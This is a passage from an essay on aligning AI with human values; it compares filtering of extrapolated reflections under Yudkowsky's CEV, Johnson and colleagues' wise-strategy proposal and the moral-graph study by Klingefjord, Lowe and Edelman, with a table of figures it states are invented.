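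Other filters could give quite different results. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Filter | Reflections kept | Of these, endorse the policy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Wise-reasoning score, with points for compromise | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| The same score without those points | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Names every affected group | 70 | 41 | 59% |
| Asks the residents what they want | 50 | 20 | 40% |

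A designer who saw these results before choosing a filter could produce a majority on either side. Yudkowsky was willing to let a procedure try a few definitions of what humanity wants, provided that it looked only for coherence, took the first acceptable result and didn't force agreement where none existed. His example varied how far to extrapolate and which of two orders to follow. He would allow programmers three attempts, which he calculated would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. A filter that can require each of four habits at a low, medium or high level has 81 (3⁴) versions, so choosing freely among them would give a designer about 6.3 bits.

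Committing to a filter in advance would prevent that kind of selection, but wouldn't show that the filter was a good one. Repairing the failed reflections would be more informative. The machine discarded 60, of which 23 endorsed the policy and 37 opposed it. It could run each again and supply whatever was missing, such as a conversation with the residents. Suppose 6 opponents then endorse the policy and 3 supporters turn against it. Support across all 100 reflections is now 58 per cent. Better reasoning has raised it by 3 points, while the filter raised it by 25, mostly by removing opponents who would have kept their opinion after reasoning well. If 25 opponents had changed sides and no supporters had, support would be 80 per cent, matching the filter's result, so the filter would have fairly predicted the effect of better reasoning.

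Repair also fits Yudkowsky's view that if even the best people need further extrapolation, the machine may as well extrapolate everyone. Filtering is most objectionable if the hundred reflections come from a hundred people, because it then excludes 60 of them. If they all come from Nora, the filter only decides which of her reflections represent her. If ten people each reflect ten times, a filter applied to the whole pool might keep every reflection from four people and none from the other six. Keeping the best four reflections from each person would avoid this.

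### Good strategies instead of the right values

Johnson and colleagues would give AI systems good reasoning strategies instead of the "right" values, and would not use extrapolated wishes. They suspect engineers will need to build wise social interaction in addition to alignment, or perhaps instead of it. One strategy they suggest is a bias towards inaction, in which the AI refrains from an action that risks harm according to any one of several conflicting human norms. Following this rule takes wise reasoning, because the AI has to learn what the conflicting norms are and avoid overconfidence.

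Choosing a strategy still settles some moral questions, though fewer than choosing a complete set of values would. In the case of the riverside village, one norm counts moving the village as a harm to the older residents, and another counts leaving the children behind an unsound wall as a harm to the children. An AI biased towards inaction would leave everyone where they are, because it treats harm from acting as worse than harm from doing nothing, a view many people reject. Each norm the AI takes into account also gives somebody another veto.

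The circularity objection applies again when engineers train such a system. Johnson and colleagues suggest teaching a model first to recognize when a strategy such as humility is appropriate, and then to carry it out. The engineers could compare the model's behaviour with what a wise human would do, but they would have to decide which humans are wise. Johnson and colleagues also mention judging whether the model's explanations are acceptable. This does not require a wise human, but it might reward explanations that only sound good.

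Johnson and colleagues' proposal has a safeguard that an extrapolation lacks. They describe AI as a new kind of agent within society, which institutions such as governments and markets should help to guide. They want people and machines to keep adjusting their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the principles and judgments fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. If developers chose a poor criterion of wisdom, the people living with the results could object. In an extrapolation, the same criterion would have shaped the simulated people whose objections mattered. But the safeguard works only while institutions are strong enough to correct the AI, and Yudkowsky wrote CEV for a machine that might be too powerful for anyone to correct.

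### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked ordinary people to judge which values are wiser. They define a value as a set of things that a person attends to when making a choice and cares about for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open, which is only a practical concern, and that it suits an intimate conversation, which reflects a value.

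One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. It may clarify what was really important about the earlier value, or balance that value with others. The researchers turned this definition into a procedure:

1. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone wants to know what weapons the January 6th rioters used.
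2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If the participant answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made in their own life. It then summarized their value on a card, and merged cards that expressed the same value.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser.
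4. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows together form what they call a moral graph.
5. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. A value gains more from an arrow if the value at the other end also ranks highly.

On the parenting question, participants agreed that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser. Both values are meant to lead to a sense of achievement, and curiosity seemed the better way to reach it. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because those are different goods.

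The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89.1 per cent) felt well represented, and 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for the others. When the researchers showed participants where their own value ended up, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues later cite this figure as evidence that people endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because a person can think their value's position is fair and still prefer it to the one ranked wiser.

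They also checked whether the method would favor the values of people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations, a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging because nobody had chosen experts in advance, but it concerns only one value on one question.

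The graph contained just one small cycle, in which a chain of wiser values leads back to where it began. This is limited evidence of agreement on divisive subjects, because the 100 arrows cover fewer than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 values, so the participants had few opportunities to contradict one another.

The method handles the circularity objection roughly as Yudkowsky recommended, by starting from people's present judgments and moving in short steps. It handles the objection about power less well, because the researchers supplied the definition of "wiser", drawing on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, and had GPT-4 write each story to make the change seem a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they need to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They could have the model write a story in which someone moves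 from curiosity to discipline, and see whether a majority approves of that as well. The interviews might also influence participants. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report such an effect in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*.

One published interview resembles Leah's case. A Christian participant wanted the chatbot to tell the girl that abortion is murder. After several questions, GPT-4 offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", for having the chatbot help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians but refused to encourage anyone to follow what she considered a false religion. When GPT-4 asked again, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value. The published card doesn't include her restriction. Some of the agreement in the graph may therefore come from leaving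 out what people disagree about.

Klingefjord and colleagues criticize CEV for treating people as black boxes whose wishes a machine has to infer. Their graph, by contrast, is open to inspection, and anyone can trace a value back to the people who expressed it. The graph couldn't replace the draft condition, because it ranks values and not ways of reasoning. But it might help with the fourth requirement, since some of its values describe how to balance two concerns in a particular context.

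Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the graph may do poorly in situations where no human has yet become wise, which is where extrapolation would need it most. They hope a superintelligence could add new values and arrows, and that people could check each addition. But the superintelligence could arrive at a distant value through a series of short steps, each approved by a majority, even though most people had rejected at least one of them. If 60 per cent of people approve each of three steps, and approval of each step is independent of the others, only 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, approve all three.

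In 2024 the team was training a model on a larger graph and didn't yet know whether users would prefer it. All three researchers also contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment*, which places their account of values in a wider family called thick models of value. These models give values a definite structure, so that a machine can tell a value from a passing taste or an addiction. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They want such models to separate changes of mind that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation, a distinction that an extrapolation procedure also needs. They propose to base the distinction on philosophical models of moral learning, so somebody would still have to choose the model.
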